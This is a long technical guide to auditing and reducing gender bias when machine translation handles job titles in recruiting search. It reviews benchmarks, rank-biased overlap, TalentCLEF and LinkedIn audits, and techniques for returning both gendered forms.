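Many well-known tests measure whether a translator keeps a gender that the source states, not which gender it chooses when the source doesn't state one. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019) introduced WinoMT, on which many of these tests are based. Each of its English sentences mentions two people by occupation and contains a pronoun that shows the gender of one of them. A translation that gives that person the other gender is wrong, whereas either gender is acceptable when the source is ambiguous. *ConGA* calls the wrong translations "errors" and uses "bias" only for the ambiguous cases.

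In *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, Kappl (2025) built a German test set of 288 sentences. German job titles already mark gender, so the translator only has to preserve it, yet Google Translate turned "die Managerin" (the female manager) into the masculine Spanish "el gerente". Across six systems and seven target languages, gender accuracy ranged from 37.0% to 95.8%. For Spanish, GPT-4o-mini reached 95.8%, SYSTRAN 94.1%, DeepL 83.1% and Google Translate 66.8%. True accuracy may be somewhat higher because Kappl counted a translation as wrong when the evaluation software couldn't detect its gender.

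A translator may also choose the correct gender by luck. One that always writes "ingeniero" gets every male engineer right without using the pronoun. Manna and colleagues therefore paired sentences that differed only in "he" or "she" and gave credit only when both translations were right. TowerInstruct's score dropped from 58.6% on the ordinary test to 36.7% on the pairs, and Llama 2's from 48.9% to 13.1%. Llama 2 and TowerBase never produced the Italian feminine for "mechanic".

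These results matter to a recruiter who deliberately types a gendered title, but they can't replace a test with words that don't specify gender. A translator could preserve every stated gender and still use the masculine form of "engineer" whenever the gender is unstated.

### How often neutral and inclusive forms appear

Machine translators seldom avoid choosing a gender. In *FairTranslate*, 806 of the sentence pairs have an inclusive French translation, with forms such as "infirmier.ière" for "nurse". When told only to translate, each of the four models used an inclusive form for 0 to 5 of these. Llama 3.3 70B did best, with 86, after the researchers told it to avoid gender bias and listed some inclusive forms.

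Instructions can do more than that result of about 11% suggests, because the researchers had also told the models to use the inclusive forms only on explicit request. Without that restriction, the models tended to make every sentence neutral. They also often translated the English "they" as a plural when it referred to one person.

*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) describes a test in which language models had to translate inclusively. On GeNTE, a set of sentences for testing gender-neutral translation, only 6% of the outputs were inclusive and 82% were gendered. On another set, Neo-GATE, 46% were fully inclusive, but the models often misused new gender-neutral endings. About 40% of these appeared in words that were already neutral or did not refer to a person.

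Neutral forms are more common in the plural, where German has established options such as "Praktizierende" (practitioners). When Lardelli and colleagues put plural nouns into real passages, GPT-3.5 and DeepL used neutral forms about 15% of the time. Most of these neutral forms were for words that are already neutral in German or have a common neutral plural. The study found no significant benefit from the added context.

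### How to run the test

The test needs a list of job titles, and the best source is the search log. The list should record how often each title occurs and keep it exactly as recruiters typed it, including capital letters, plurals and abbreviations, because small differences can matter. Farkas and Németh found that Google Translate could switch between "he" and "she" when a Hungarian sentence started with a capital letter or dropped its article. The list should also include jobs done mostly by women and jobs done mostly by men. With engineering titles alone, a masculine translation could come from either a stereotype or a masculine default.

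A native speaker should then check which titles have two forms in the target language. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) cites an Icelandic study in which 381 of 394 job terms were grammatically masculine. These words are correct for a person of any gender, so counting them as masculine choices would make the translator look biased where only one form exists.

The test should use the same programming interface, model version, language settings and glossary as the search system. In 2020, Google Translate's website offered both "he" and "she" for a single Hungarian sentence, but its document translation gave only one. Someone who types job titles into a public website may therefore see better results than the search system gets. If the translator is a language model, the test should also use the same instructions, since Murillo and colleagues warn that small changes to these can noticeably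 alter the translation.

Each title should be tested on its own, in the longer queries from the log, and in a sentence that gives no gender. Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, provide ready-made ambiguous sentences with occupations. Oprea (2025), in *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT*, used 175 sentences with five target languages and coded the results by hand. Some titles with a stated gender, such as "female mechanic", should also be included and counted separately. If titles marked as female still come out masculine, the translator may hardly ever produce the feminine form, which would also make it harder to get both forms from it.

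**The tester should repeat each input**, because a sampling model may translate it differently each time. A deterministic translator gives the same answer until the vendor updates it. Many studies set the temperature to 0 so that others can reproduce the results, and Murillo and colleagues acknowledge that this hides the variation in ordinary use. If a translator writes "ingeniera" in one run out of ten, 20 runs will miss it about 12% of the time (0.9^20), and 30 runs about 4%. The tester should also ask whether the search system stores translations for reuse. If it does, it will reuse the first random choice until someone clears the store.

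**The outputs are best labelled by hand.** When Lardelli and colleagues asked GPT-4 to classify German translations, it recognised only 3 of 26 neutral forms. Newer models may do better, but a job-title test is usually small enough for a person to label. A useful rule from *ConGA* is to label a masculine word as masculine even if the writer might have meant it to include everyone, because an index stores the word itself.

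The table shows what the results might look like for English to Spanish, with 20 runs per input. The numbers are invented.

| Input | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral | Inclusive | Mistranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 1 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| We need a nurse for the night shift | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| engineer | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| female engineer (gender stated) | 2 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
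| receptionist | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| cook | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

In this example, the translator almost always makes "nurse" feminine and "engineer" masculine. It can produce "ingeniera" when given "female engineer", but never does so for "engineer" alone. The two masculine results for "female engineer" are errors and don't count as forced choices. A summary should also weight each title by how often recruiters search for it, because a skewed result for "nurse" matters more than one for a title they rarely search for.

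The last two rows show why job titles need testing both alone and in sentences. Spanish "recepcionista" (receptionist) is the same word for men and women, and only the article changes ("el" or "la"). Murillo and colleagues determined gender from the article where they could, and found that receptionists came out masculine far more often than expected from employment figures. This bias is real in sentences, but a recruiter who types only "receptionist" gets a word that covers both men and women. Published rates from sentences can therefore overstate the problem for some titles.

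Translations of other titles get worse without a sentence for context. "Cook" on its own might become "cocinar" (to cook), which isn't a job title. The translator also relies more on its default gender when a word appears alone.

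## Measure the effect on search results and rankings

Testing the translator shows which gendered form enters the search. Measuring how much that form affects the results requires running searches and checking which candidates they return.

Researchers have mostly measured this effect by searching twice, once with the masculine form of a job title and once with the feminine, and comparing the two lists of results. The more the lists differ, the more a translator that has to choose a gender affects which candidates the recruiter sees. These experiments rarely include a machine translator, so they measure how much a gendered word could change the results once it reaches the index.

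### How rank-biased overlap works

The usual score for comparing the two lists is rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, devised for lists that may be incomplete or share only some of their items. RBO goes down both lists one rank at a time. At each depth d, it counts the items that appear in the first d places of both lists and divides by d. The result is the agreement at that depth, A_d. RBO is a weighted average of these agreements, which Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, write in a form equivalent to this:

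RBO = ((1 − p) / p) × (A₁p + A₂p² + A₃p³ + …)

The persistence p, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. It can stand for the chance that a reader who has looked at one result goes on to the next. At p = 0.9, the reader looks at ten results on average, and the first ten depths carry 65% of the weight. For a recruiter who typically reads about fifty profiles, p = 0.98 would fit better.

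Suppose a database contains four nurses. Luis and Juan wrote "enfermero", and Ana and Eva wrote "enfermera". A search for the masculine form ranks them Luis, Juan, Ana, Eva, and a search for the feminine form ranks them Ana, Eva, Luis, Juan.

| Depth | In both lists so far | Agreement | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 2 | nobody | 0 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
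| 3 | Ana and Luis | 2/3 | 0.081 | 0.125 |
| 4 | all four | 1 | 0.073 | 0.063 |
| Beyond 4 | no more items | 1 (assumed) | 0.656 | 0.063 |

The RBO formula sums over infinitely many ranks, but these lists have only four, so the usual estimate assumes that the agreement at rank four continues. For the same two lists, that gives an RBO of 0.78 at p = 0.9 and 0.21 at p = 0.5. Most of the 0.78 comes from the assumed agreement beyond rank four. An RBO score is therefore hard to interpret without p and the length of the lists.

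Ties can also distort the score. Corsi and Urbano looked at six years of entries to a web search competition and found that, on average, 77% contained tied documents. Software often breaks ties by document number, which puts the tied documents in the same order in both lists and makes the lists look more alike than they are. Job-title searches are likely to produce many ties, since an exact search for "enfermera" may give the same score to every profile that contains only that title. An audit of job titles would benefit from Corsi and Urbano's version of RBO, which averages over every possible order of the tied items.

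### Lawyers, masculine and feminine

In *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of how a gendered job title affects rankings. They work at Avature, whose staff also help to organise TalentCLEF. They started with a set of English job titles in which people had already marked the matches. They then used Google Translate to produce masculine and feminine versions of each title in German, Spanish, French and Portuguese, with a short template sentence to force the gender. They counted a title as neutral if both versions were the same.

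This left between 60 (French) and 99 (German) pairs of search titles. The researchers used five multilingual embedding models, without extra training, to search with both members of each pair, first in a collection of masculine titles and then in a collection of feminine ones. In each cell of the table, the first number is the average RBO over the masculine collection and the second is the average over the feminine collection.

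| Model | German | Spanish | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5, base | 0.890 / 0.832 | 0.906 / 0.876 | 0.927 / 0.868 | 0.924 / 0.872 |
| Multilingual E5, large | 0.897 / 0.864 | 0.911 / 0.868 | 0.939 / 0.880 | 0.924 / 0.875 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.913 / 0.908 | 0.908 / 0.904 | 0.927 / 0.923 | 0.902 / 0.901 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, large | 0.925 / 0.920 | 0.914 / 0.909 | 0.944 / 0.942 | 0.929 / 0.927 |
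| MiniLM | 0.910 / 0.901 | 0.944 / 0.943 | 0.945 / 0.945 | 0.951 / 0.951 |

No model gave the same ranking for the masculine and feminine forms of the titles. Scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.95 for the masculine forms and went as low as 0.83 for the feminine forms.

It is hard to say how bad a score of 0.89 is because the paper's description of its metric is inconsistent. García-Sardiña and colleagues describe RBO as giving exponentially less weight to lower ranks, but the formula they print has no weights and averages the agreement over every depth of the list. For the four nurses, that gives (0 + 0 + 2/3 + 1) / 4, or 0.42. They also state that the lowest possible score is 0.5, for a list compared with its own reverse, but under the printed formula this is true only for lists of two or three items.

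In a longer list of n items, a ranking and its reverse share no items in their top halves. At any depth d beyond that, they share 2d − n items, so their agreement is 2 − n/d. Averaged over all depths of a long list, their agreement is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31. Two unrelated rankings would score about 0.5, because they share d²/n items on average at depth d, so their agreement rises evenly from almost 0 to 1. If the scores follow the printed formula, 0.89 is far above chance.

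An unweighted average over a long list depends very little on the top of it. Each collection held roughly 2,000 titles, so the first 20 depths make up about 1% of the score. Two rankings of 2,000 titles could have no title in common in their top 20 and still score almost 0.99. García-Sardiña and colleagues conclude from scores a few points below 1 that gender significantly affects the top ranks. That may well be true, but scores from the printed formula can't show it. If they used the weighted version instead, the scores would reflect the top ranks more, but the value of p is missing.

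The better evidence is a single case printed in full. Of all the Spanish pairs, "abogado" and "abogada" (lawyer) had the lowest RBO with the base E5 model. Both searches ran over the same masculine titles, but their top-20 lists had only ten titles in common. The masculine query returned "abogado" first, followed mostly by kinds of lawyer, such as trial and criminal lawyers. Only two of its 20 results contained a word like "associate" or "assistant". The feminine query returned a town planner in twelfth place and eight junior titles, including a legal assistant in sixth and a legal intern in twentieth.

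The model may have learned to associate women lawyers with junior jobs, but the wording of the job titles could also explain the result. All 20 results for "abogado" contain the word "abogado", compared with 11 of the 20 for "abogada". The titles in the collection are masculine, so "abogada" has no exact match, and the model may have returned other legal jobs instead, many of which happen to be junior. This example was also chosen because it is the worst case in Spanish. Under either explanation, someone whose title ends in "-a" would see different jobs.

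The study's other measure, mean average precision (MAP), supports the more mundane explanation in Spanish. MAP scores how well a ranking puts the relevant titles first. When the titles in the collection were masculine, masculine queries scored higher with all five models. The smaller Universal Sentence Encoder, for example, scored 0.478 for masculine queries and 0.449 for feminine ones. When the titles were feminine, feminine queries scored higher with four of the five models, and the same encoder scored 0.470 for feminine queries and 0.439 for masculine ones. Results were usually worse when the query and the titles differed in gender, which is what a forced choice of gender would cause.

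In French, masculine queries did better even when the titles being searched were feminine. This could reflect a real bias toward masculine forms, but it could also come from poor data, because the researchers corrected only the Spanish translations by hand and left the Google Translate output for the other three languages unedited.

MiniLM had the highest RBO in most of the comparisons but the lowest MAP of the five models, so choosing a model by gender stability alone would have meant choosing the one that was worst at finding the right jobs.

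### What two rounds of TalentCLEF found

*Overview of the TalentCLEF 2025* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) describes the first TalentCLEF competition, which repeated this kind of test with more systems and better data. The organisers took job titles from real applications and had professional linguists translate them, with masculine, feminine and neutral forms in Spanish and German where these existed. Teams ranked titles by their similarity to a given title, and the organisers compared the rankings for pairs such as "enfermero" and "enfermera".

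Averaged over the two languages, the twelve teams had RBO scores between 0.78 and 1.00, with eleven above 0.91. AlexU-NLP, the team with the best MAP, scored 0.976 without doing anything specific about gender. NT, which matched titles through job descriptions written by a language model, had the lowest score, 0.78. Generated text could well make a ranking less stable, but the overview doesn't show whether this would be because the model writes something different for "abogada" than for "abogado" or because its output changes every time.

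Two teams, NLPnorth and Ixa, scored a perfect 1.00. NLPnorth used a classification-based system and had a respectable MAP of 0.469. Ixa translated every title into English first, which removed the gender and made its rankings identical for men and women, but its MAP of 0.171 was the lowest in the competition.

The 2025 competition also tested English queries against Spanish and German titles, but only for accuracy. The 2026 round was the first to test gender across languages. Gasco and colleagues created pairs of whole CVs that differed only in gender markers, such as the name and the job title. They compared the rankings in three settings: English vacancies with English CVs, English vacancies with Spanish CVs, and Spanish vacancies with Spanish CVs.

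| System | English–English | English–Spanish | Spanish–Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| classum (highest) | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| DevoMatcher | 0.949 | 0.867 | 0.911 |
| UBCS | 0.862 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.792 | 0.780 | 0.784 |
| VerbaNex (lowest) | 0.758 | 0.585 | 0.745 |
| Average of all 12 systems | 0.888 | 0.846 | 0.883 |

All twelve systems were less stable when an English vacancy was matched with Spanish CVs than when both were in English. Spanish grammar can't fully explain this, because the Spanish–Spanish average is almost as high as the English–English one. The last two columns use the same Spanish CVs and differ only in the language of the vacancy, yet ten of the twelve systems scored lower with the English vacancy, and the other two were practically level. Matching across languages seems to make rankings more sensitive to gender, at least in weaker systems.

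This should not be attributed to machine translation. TalentCLEF's *Description of the Corpus* explains that the organisers wrote the CVs in English, translated them into Spanish with language models and had people check the result. The translation is therefore in the test data, and the overview's summary of the competing systems lists no translation step. *VerbaNex at TalentCLEF 2026* (Moreno Novoa, Martínez-Santos and Puertas, 2026) describes a system that compared multilingual embeddings, added a BM25 search and re-ranked the results with a second model. VerbaNex's score fell from 0.758 to 0.585. The paper reports a MAP of 0.558 when vacancies and CVs were both in English, and 0.358 when the vacancies were in English and the CVs in Spanish. A system that can't clearly distinguish which Spanish CVs fit an English vacancy gives many of them similar scores, so a small change in wording can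 move a CV many places in the ranking.

Most English job titles are the same for men and women, so the English pairs must differ mainly in the names, yet their average score is only 0.888. Names may also account for much of the change in the other two columns, so these scores don't show how much effect changing "enfermero" to "enfermera" would have on its own. Gasco and colleagues warn that a high score shows stability under these particular changes and doesn't prove fairness in general.

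### When only the grammar changes

*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) presents 4,019 artificial profiles without names, in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch. The researchers, who work for the freelancer marketplace Malt, had a language model write the profiles. They made a second version of 669 profiles, changing only the pronouns, job titles and grammatical agreement. In French, for example, "un consultant expérimenté" became "une consultante expérimentée". They then used eleven embedding models to rank each version separately against the same competitors.

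In English and Dutch, changing a freelancer's gender had almost no effect on the rankings. The average shift was under half a place for every model searching with full project descriptions, and no freelancer entered or left the top ten. This strengthens the suspicion that names accounted for much of the effect in the English TalentCLEF scores, though the two tests used different systems and data.

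The results were different in French, Spanish and German. Jouanneau and colleagues took every case where at least one of a profile's two versions reached the top ten and counted how often both did. With the base E5 model in French, both versions reached it in 20% of these cases, and only one did in the other 80%. With Qwen3, a newer model, both reached it in 83% of cases in French, 80% in Spanish and 72% in German. Some of the extreme results may rest on very few cases, since most profiles don't come close to the top ten for any given project.

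The study also measures which version ranks higher, using a score from −1, when the masculine version ranks higher every time the two ranks differ, to 1, when the feminine version does. The base E5 model scored between −0.97 and −0.99 in the three languages. Arctic Embed 2.0, which was the best at finding suitable freelancers, stayed within 0.12 of zero, and a few models tended to rank the feminine versions higher when the queries were short. The bias depends on the model, but neither the model's size nor its general quality predicts it.

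Jouanneau and colleagues connect the masculine advantage with an earlier finding that the embeddings of feminine job titles are further from those of their English translations than masculine ones are. If that finding holds, a search that compares embeddings directly would place "lawyer" closer to "abogado" than to "abogada". Women could then rank lower even in a cross-language search that uses no translator, so replacing the translator with embeddings wouldn't necessarily fix the problem.

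The profiles were artificial and mostly covered technology work, and only one person checked the twins. A model can also get a stable score because it handles the language poorly. One small model, trained mainly on English, had perfect top-ten stability in Spanish, probably because it barely detects Spanish word endings.

### What a stable ranking can hide

RBO compares two lists only with each other, so it doesn't measure whether both omit people who should have been included. Suppose a tool turns both "enfermero" and "enfermera" into the same internal search, which finds only profiles with the feminine form. The RBO is 1.00 because the two lists are identical, even though neither includes any men.

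The same thing happens with a neutral query. If the translator is deterministic, a recruiter who searches for "nurse" twice gets the same women both times. RBO also can't show whether men or women lose out, because swapping the two lists leaves the score unchanged. García-Sardiña and colleagues couldn't have detected this kind of omission anyway, because they searched masculine and feminine titles in separate collections, so the two forms were never ranked against each other.

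An employer therefore also needs to measure recall for each form of the title, as in the example with 200 nurses, and each form's share of the first 20 or 50 results.

### An audit of LinkedIn's search for recruiters

*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, which Behzad, Devic and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, is the best public example of measuring gender shares in a live product. They used an ordinary subscription to the cheaper version of LinkedIn's recruiting tool and didn't ask the company's permission. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran 78 queries and collected results for about 26,000 candidates. They inferred each person's gender mainly from the first name, and these labels agreed with hand-made ones 95% of the time.

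LinkedIn had already published a method for balancing its results by gender. According to a 2019 paper by its engineers, the system first retrieves a pool of relevant candidates, then ranks them so that, at every depth, each gender's share stays as close as possible to its share of the pool. The audit tested whether the results matched this description. Its main measure is skew, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top k results to its share of the pool. A skew of zero means the two shares are equal. If women are 40% of the pool and 20% of the top 25, their skew is ln(0.5), or about −0.69.

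Women were under-represented in the first 25 results of nearly every query for which the researchers could collect the full list. The gap shrank further down the list and had almost disappeared by ranks 75 to 100. LinkedIn had reported an average skew of −0.011 for the worse-off gender in the top 100. On the twelve queries with the most complete data, Behzad and colleagues found significantly lower values in the top 25, 50, 75 and 100. Some skew is unavoidable at the very top, since three places can't be 40% female, but the gap remained after they subtracted the unavoidable skew.

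When searches were repeated on five consecutive days, the share of women who had dropped out of the top 25 and the top 50 by a later day was about seven percentage points higher than the share of men. A recruiter who repeats a search a few days later is therefore a little less likely to find the same women again than the same men.

The audit shows that a large hiring product can rank women lower even when the search terms aren't gendered, so an unequal list isn't by itself evidence of a translation fault. Translation had no identifiable role in this case. The researchers searched from New York State for American jobs, the paper doesn't mention translation, and English job titles seldom indicate gender.

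Skew can also miss exclusion by translation, because it compares the top of the list only with the pool that the system retrieved. If a query for "enfermera" retrieves only women, women are 100% of both the pool and the top 25, so their skew is zero even if the search excluded men. LinkedIn's balancing method would have the same weakness, because it can only rearrange people who are already in the pool. To detect a translation fault, an auditor has to know who was in the database before the search.

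### How to audit the whole search

Employers and vendors can measure the effect on search results and rankings much more easily than outsiders can. They can also avoid guessing anyone's gender, because a plain text search of the database shows which form of the job title each profile contains.

For a cleaner comparison, the auditor can build a test collection by writing masculine, feminine, inclusive and neutral versions of each suitable profile, with the same experience and skills and no names. Adjectives and participles have to change along with the job title. A language model can do the rewriting, but somebody should check its output for the errors Jouanneau and colleagues list, such as altered technical terms or a changed gender for another person mentioned in the text. Since the versions describe the same qualifications, any difference in whether they appear or how they rank comes from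 the system. Some search software hides near-duplicates, so the auditor may need to index the versions separately.

The queries should be the same gender-neutral terms from the search log that were used to test the translator. Each query needs four runs on the same copy of the index. The first uses the live system, including the translator. In the second and third, the auditor bypasses the translator and enters the masculine form and then the feminine form by hand. The fourth is the reference run, with all the forms entered together.

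The table uses invented numbers to show possible results of a search for "engineer". The collection holds 50 masculine and 50 feminine versions of the same profiles, and the recruiter sees the first 50 results. To stay short, the example omits inclusive and neutral versions.

| Run | Masculine profiles in first 50 | Feminine profiles in first 50 | Feminine profiles in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live system (translator writes "ingeniero") | 43 | 7 | 1 |
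| "ingeniero" by hand | 43 | 7 | 1 |
| "ingeniera" by hand | 9 | 41 | 18 |
| All forms supplied | 27 | 23 | 9 |

In the live system, recall is 86% for the masculine profiles and 14% for the feminine ones, a gap of 72 percentage points. In the reference run, which supplies all gendered forms, recall is 54% and 46%, a gap of 8 points. The forced gender choice accounts for the other 64 points, so repairing the translator would remove most of the gap. The remaining 8 points have another source, such as embeddings that favour masculine titles. If the gap in the reference run had been 60 points, even a perfect translator would have made little difference.

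The runs with a single form test whether gender is the cause. In the example, the live results match those for "ingeniero" typed by hand, so the translator's only error was choosing the masculine. If the live system had found far fewer profiles of both kinds, the more likely cause would be an ordinary mistranslation, such as "cook" translated as a verb.

In the reference run, adding "enfermero" to a search for "enfermera" can push men to the top because BM25 gives rarer words more weight. In a database of 10,000 profiles where 150 contain "enfermera" and 40 contain "enfermero", the usual formula gives "enfermera" a weight of about 4.2 and "enfermero" about 5.5. The auditor should have the software count all forms of the word as one to avoid biasing the reference run.

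If the translator samples its words, the auditor can weight the results for each gendered form by how often the translator produced it. Suppose it translated "nurse" as "enfermera" in 19 runs out of 20 and as "enfermero" in the other. If the index matches exact words, average recall for men who wrote "enfermero" is 5%. This average is a little misleading because any one search returns either all of these men or none of them.

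If a system translates CVs instead of queries, the auditor can run English CVs that say "nurse" through the live translator and index them beside copies with both Spanish titles, "enfermera" and "enfermero", written in by hand. The auditor then searches for each title and checks which translated CVs are missing from the results. A system that only compares embeddings has no translator to isolate, but it is still worth comparing an English query with a reference run.

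It helps to record whether each profile was lost in the first pass, a filter, or the re-ranking. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) has a convenient format for this, a single table where each row lists a job, a CV, and the CV's rank and score before and after the change. Its method also requires the same embedding model for both versions, because a vendor's update between two runs could be mistaken for an effect of gender.

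Rankings also change for reasons unrelated to translation, as the daily turnover on LinkedIn suggests. Running the same query twice measures this variation. If two identical runs have an RBO of 0.97, a score of 0.96 between the live run and the reference run means very little. The number of queries matters too. Jouanneau and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of their queries to see how much their results depended on which queries they had picked. With only ten job titles, an audit's results would probably depend heavily on the choice of titles.

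A customer who can't see inside the product can still run a rough version of this test. They can search for "nurse", "enfermera" and "enfermero", save the three lists of results, and compare them using rank-biased overlap (RBO). If the English list is almost identical to the feminine one and very different from the masculine one, the system very probably searched for "enfermera", though embeddings that place "nurse" near the feminine word could produce a similar pattern.

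The results should stay separate for each occupation, because opposite gaps can cancel out in an average. If men lose 60 points of recall in searches for nurses and women lose 60 in searches for engineers, the average difference between men and women is zero.

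## Make the translator return every gendered form

If an audit traces missing candidates to the translator's choice of gender, the most direct repair is to make the translator return both "enfermera" and "enfermero" for "nurse". The system can then search for both, though the weight given to each form still has to be decided at the matching stage. Balancing the training data wouldn't be enough because, as Vanmassenhove points out, a translator with balanced data would still give one translation where several are correct.

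### Google Translate's paired translations

In December 2018, Google started showing both feminine and masculine translations for single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and for phrases and sentences translated from Turkish into English. The feature launched only on the Google Translate website, with the phone apps to follow, and it didn't cover non-binary gender.

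In *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, Johnson (2018) explains the method, mostly with Turkish examples. A classifier first decides whether the text leaves a person's gender open. Looking for the neutral pronoun "o" isn't enough, because Turkish speakers can omit it. For example, "Biliyor mu?" can mean "Does he know?" or "Does she know?" Google therefore trained the classifier on thousands of human-labelled sentences. Google estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous.

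The translation model then produces each version separately. Google's engineers sorted the training examples into feminine, masculine and ungendered ones, and put a marker in front of the source text to specify the translation's gender. Finally, the software checks that the feminine translation is feminine, that the masculine one is masculine, and that the two differ only in gender. If the pair fails, the user sees a single default translation.

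This check is stricter than a search engine needs. Johnson (2020) reported in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* that the method failed to show both versions for up to 40% of eligible queries, because the two translations often differed in wording as well as gender. For example, "registered nurse" might become "enfermera titulada" and "enfermero diplomado". Google had a reason to reject such pairs, since a reader might wonder why the second word had changed. But a search engine would find more people with both translations than with either one alone.

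Vanmassenhove objected in Slator that the feature covered too little, and added that no one solution would fit every language. The narrow coverage matters less for a search by job title, because the query is often a single English noun, which the feature did cover. But it didn't cover phrases such as "nurse intensive care Madrid", whole documents such as CVs, or translation into German. In 2020, Google extended the paired translations to phrases and sentences translated from English into Spanish.

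### Why the second-best translation usually has the same gender

Many translation models can return a list of their best translations, but the alternatives often keep the same gender, so "enfermero" may not appear in the list. Saunders and colleagues printed the four best German translations of five randomly chosen English sentences, and anyone's gender varied in only one of the five lists. In a sentence about a developer who couldn't communicate with a writer of unstated gender, all four translations made the writer a man. They differed only in the word for "writer" ("Schriftsteller" or "Autor") and in the wording of "could not".

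Some invented probabilities show how this happens. Suppose the model gives a masculine writer a 97% probability and a feminine one 3%. It also splits the probability 60 to 40 between the two ways of saying "could not", and 55 to 45 between the two words for "writer". The least probable masculine translation then has a probability of 0.97 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 17%. The most probable feminine one has 0.03 × 0.60 × 0.55, or about 1%, so four masculine versions fill the list. Beam search makes this worse by discarding improbable partial translations, which may remove the feminine word before the sentence is complete.

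Saunders and colleagues got around this with a second search. They used a list of word forms to look up the other gender of each word in the model's best translation, so "el" could become "la" and "médico" could become "médica". The model could then choose only among combinations of these forms. For "el médico" there are four, including the ungrammatical "la médico", which a good model should rank low. In the sentence about the writer, the feminine "Schriftstellerin" now came second.

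They measured the effect on WinoMT, where a pronoun gives the correct gender. Their software was given that gender and searched the 20 best translations for a match. This raised accuracy in Spanish from 46% to 64% with an ordinary list and to 66% with the restricted search. In German, accuracy rose from 59% to 74% and 84% respectively. Even with 20 options, the software got more than a third of the Spanish sentences wrong, either because the list lacked the right gender or because the software failed to detect it.

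These 2021 models translated full sentences. A single job title has fewer possible wordings, so "enfermero" may well appear in the list for "nurse", perhaps ranked below a plural. But a developer would have to test this for each title, and most commercial translation services may not expose the list.

### Add a cue and remove it afterwards

A simpler method is to tell the translator which gender to use. To build their test of job-title matching, García-Sardiña and colleagues put each English title into two short templates, "He is: {job title}." and "She is: {job title}." For "nurse", Google Translate would ideally return the Spanish for "He is: enfermero" and "She is: enfermera". The researchers then removed the template text, converted the titles to lower case and deleted duplicates. ("Lawyer" and "attorney" both become "abogada", for example.)

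They labelled a title neutral if it came out the same both times. The share of neutral titles varied a lot between languages. The table shows the result for the 104 titles they used as queries.

| | German | Spanish | Portuguese | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different forms | 99 | 81 | 75 | 60 |
| Same form both times | 5 | 23 | 29 | 44 |

Many of the identical results are truly neutral titles, such as Portuguese "analista de dados" (data analyst). But the results are also identical when the translator ignores the cue and writes the masculine form twice. Nobody corrected the French titles by hand, so some of the 44 "neutral" ones could be masculine titles whose feminine form never appeared. A native speaker should therefore check every title with two identical results.

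The cue works only if the translator follows it, and Kappl found large differences between translators in how reliably they keep a stated gender. A cue can also affect word choice. Vanmassenhove describes an earlier system in which a tag for the speaker's gender improved gender agreement but often led to different words. This matters for a search only if the new word means a different job.

The cue is useful because it needs only a second request, not a special feature from the provider. With a longer query, it is probably safer to apply the template to the job title alone, since a translator's training data will contain few sentences like "She is: nurse intensive care Madrid". But the method can't produce neutral forms. García-Sardiña and colleagues expected "They are: {job title}" to give a plural with a stereotyped gender.

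### Rewrite the finished translation

In 2020, Google changed how it handles gender in translations into English. The new system translates the text once and checks whether the translation specifies a gender that the source didn't. If it does, a second model rewrites the translation in the other gender, and the software checks that nothing else has changed. Since the second version is a rewrite of the first, the pair no longer fails this check because of unrelated differences in wording.

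To train the rewriter, Google automatically swapped the pronouns in a large collection of English text. Some swaps are ambiguous ("her" can become "him" or "his"), so a language model picked the most natural result. The rewriter produced the requested gender 99% of the time. Google also measured how often the system chose a gender that the source didn't specify. This fell by at least 90% for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian. For Turkish, it fell by 95%, compared with 60% under the old method.

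These high scores are for English, where the rewriter mostly has to change a few pronouns. A rewriter for Spanish has to change nouns, articles and adjectives and make them agree. Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, compared their own rewriter with an older one, GATE, on this task. When turning masculine translations into feminine ones, GATE produced 40% of the required rewrites in Spanish, 32% in Italian and 27% in French. The newer rewriter produced 69%, 59% and 73%, but more of its rewrites were wrong: about 10% compared with GATE's 5% in Spanish, 21% compared with 9% in Italian, and 11% compared with 9% in French. Both did better when turning feminine translations into masculine ones.

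Job titles on their own raise no agreement problems, but changing the ending doesn't always produce the other gendered form. *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) lists occupations in both genders, and its German words for "nanny", "Kinderbetreuer" and "Kindermädchen", differ by more than an ending, as do "Krankenpfleger" and "Krankenschwester". A rewriter needs to store such pairs as whole words.

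### Generate both forms in one pass

A sentence can mention several people of unstated gender. In an example from Garg and colleagues, "The secretary was angry with the boss", either person could be a man or a woman, so there are four correct Spanish translations. If a sentence mentions k people whose genders are independent, it has 2^k correct translations, which is 8 for three people and 1,024 for ten. Earlier systems offered only two versions, one with everyone masculine and one with everyone feminine.

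Garg and colleagues avoid writing out all the versions by producing a single translation with the alternatives inside it:

(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

Choosing freely from the three pairs gives eight sentences, but half of them are wrong because "enojado" or "enojada" (angry) must match the secretary's gender. The model therefore also links each pair to a person in the English sentence, so that all pairs belonging to the secretary change together.

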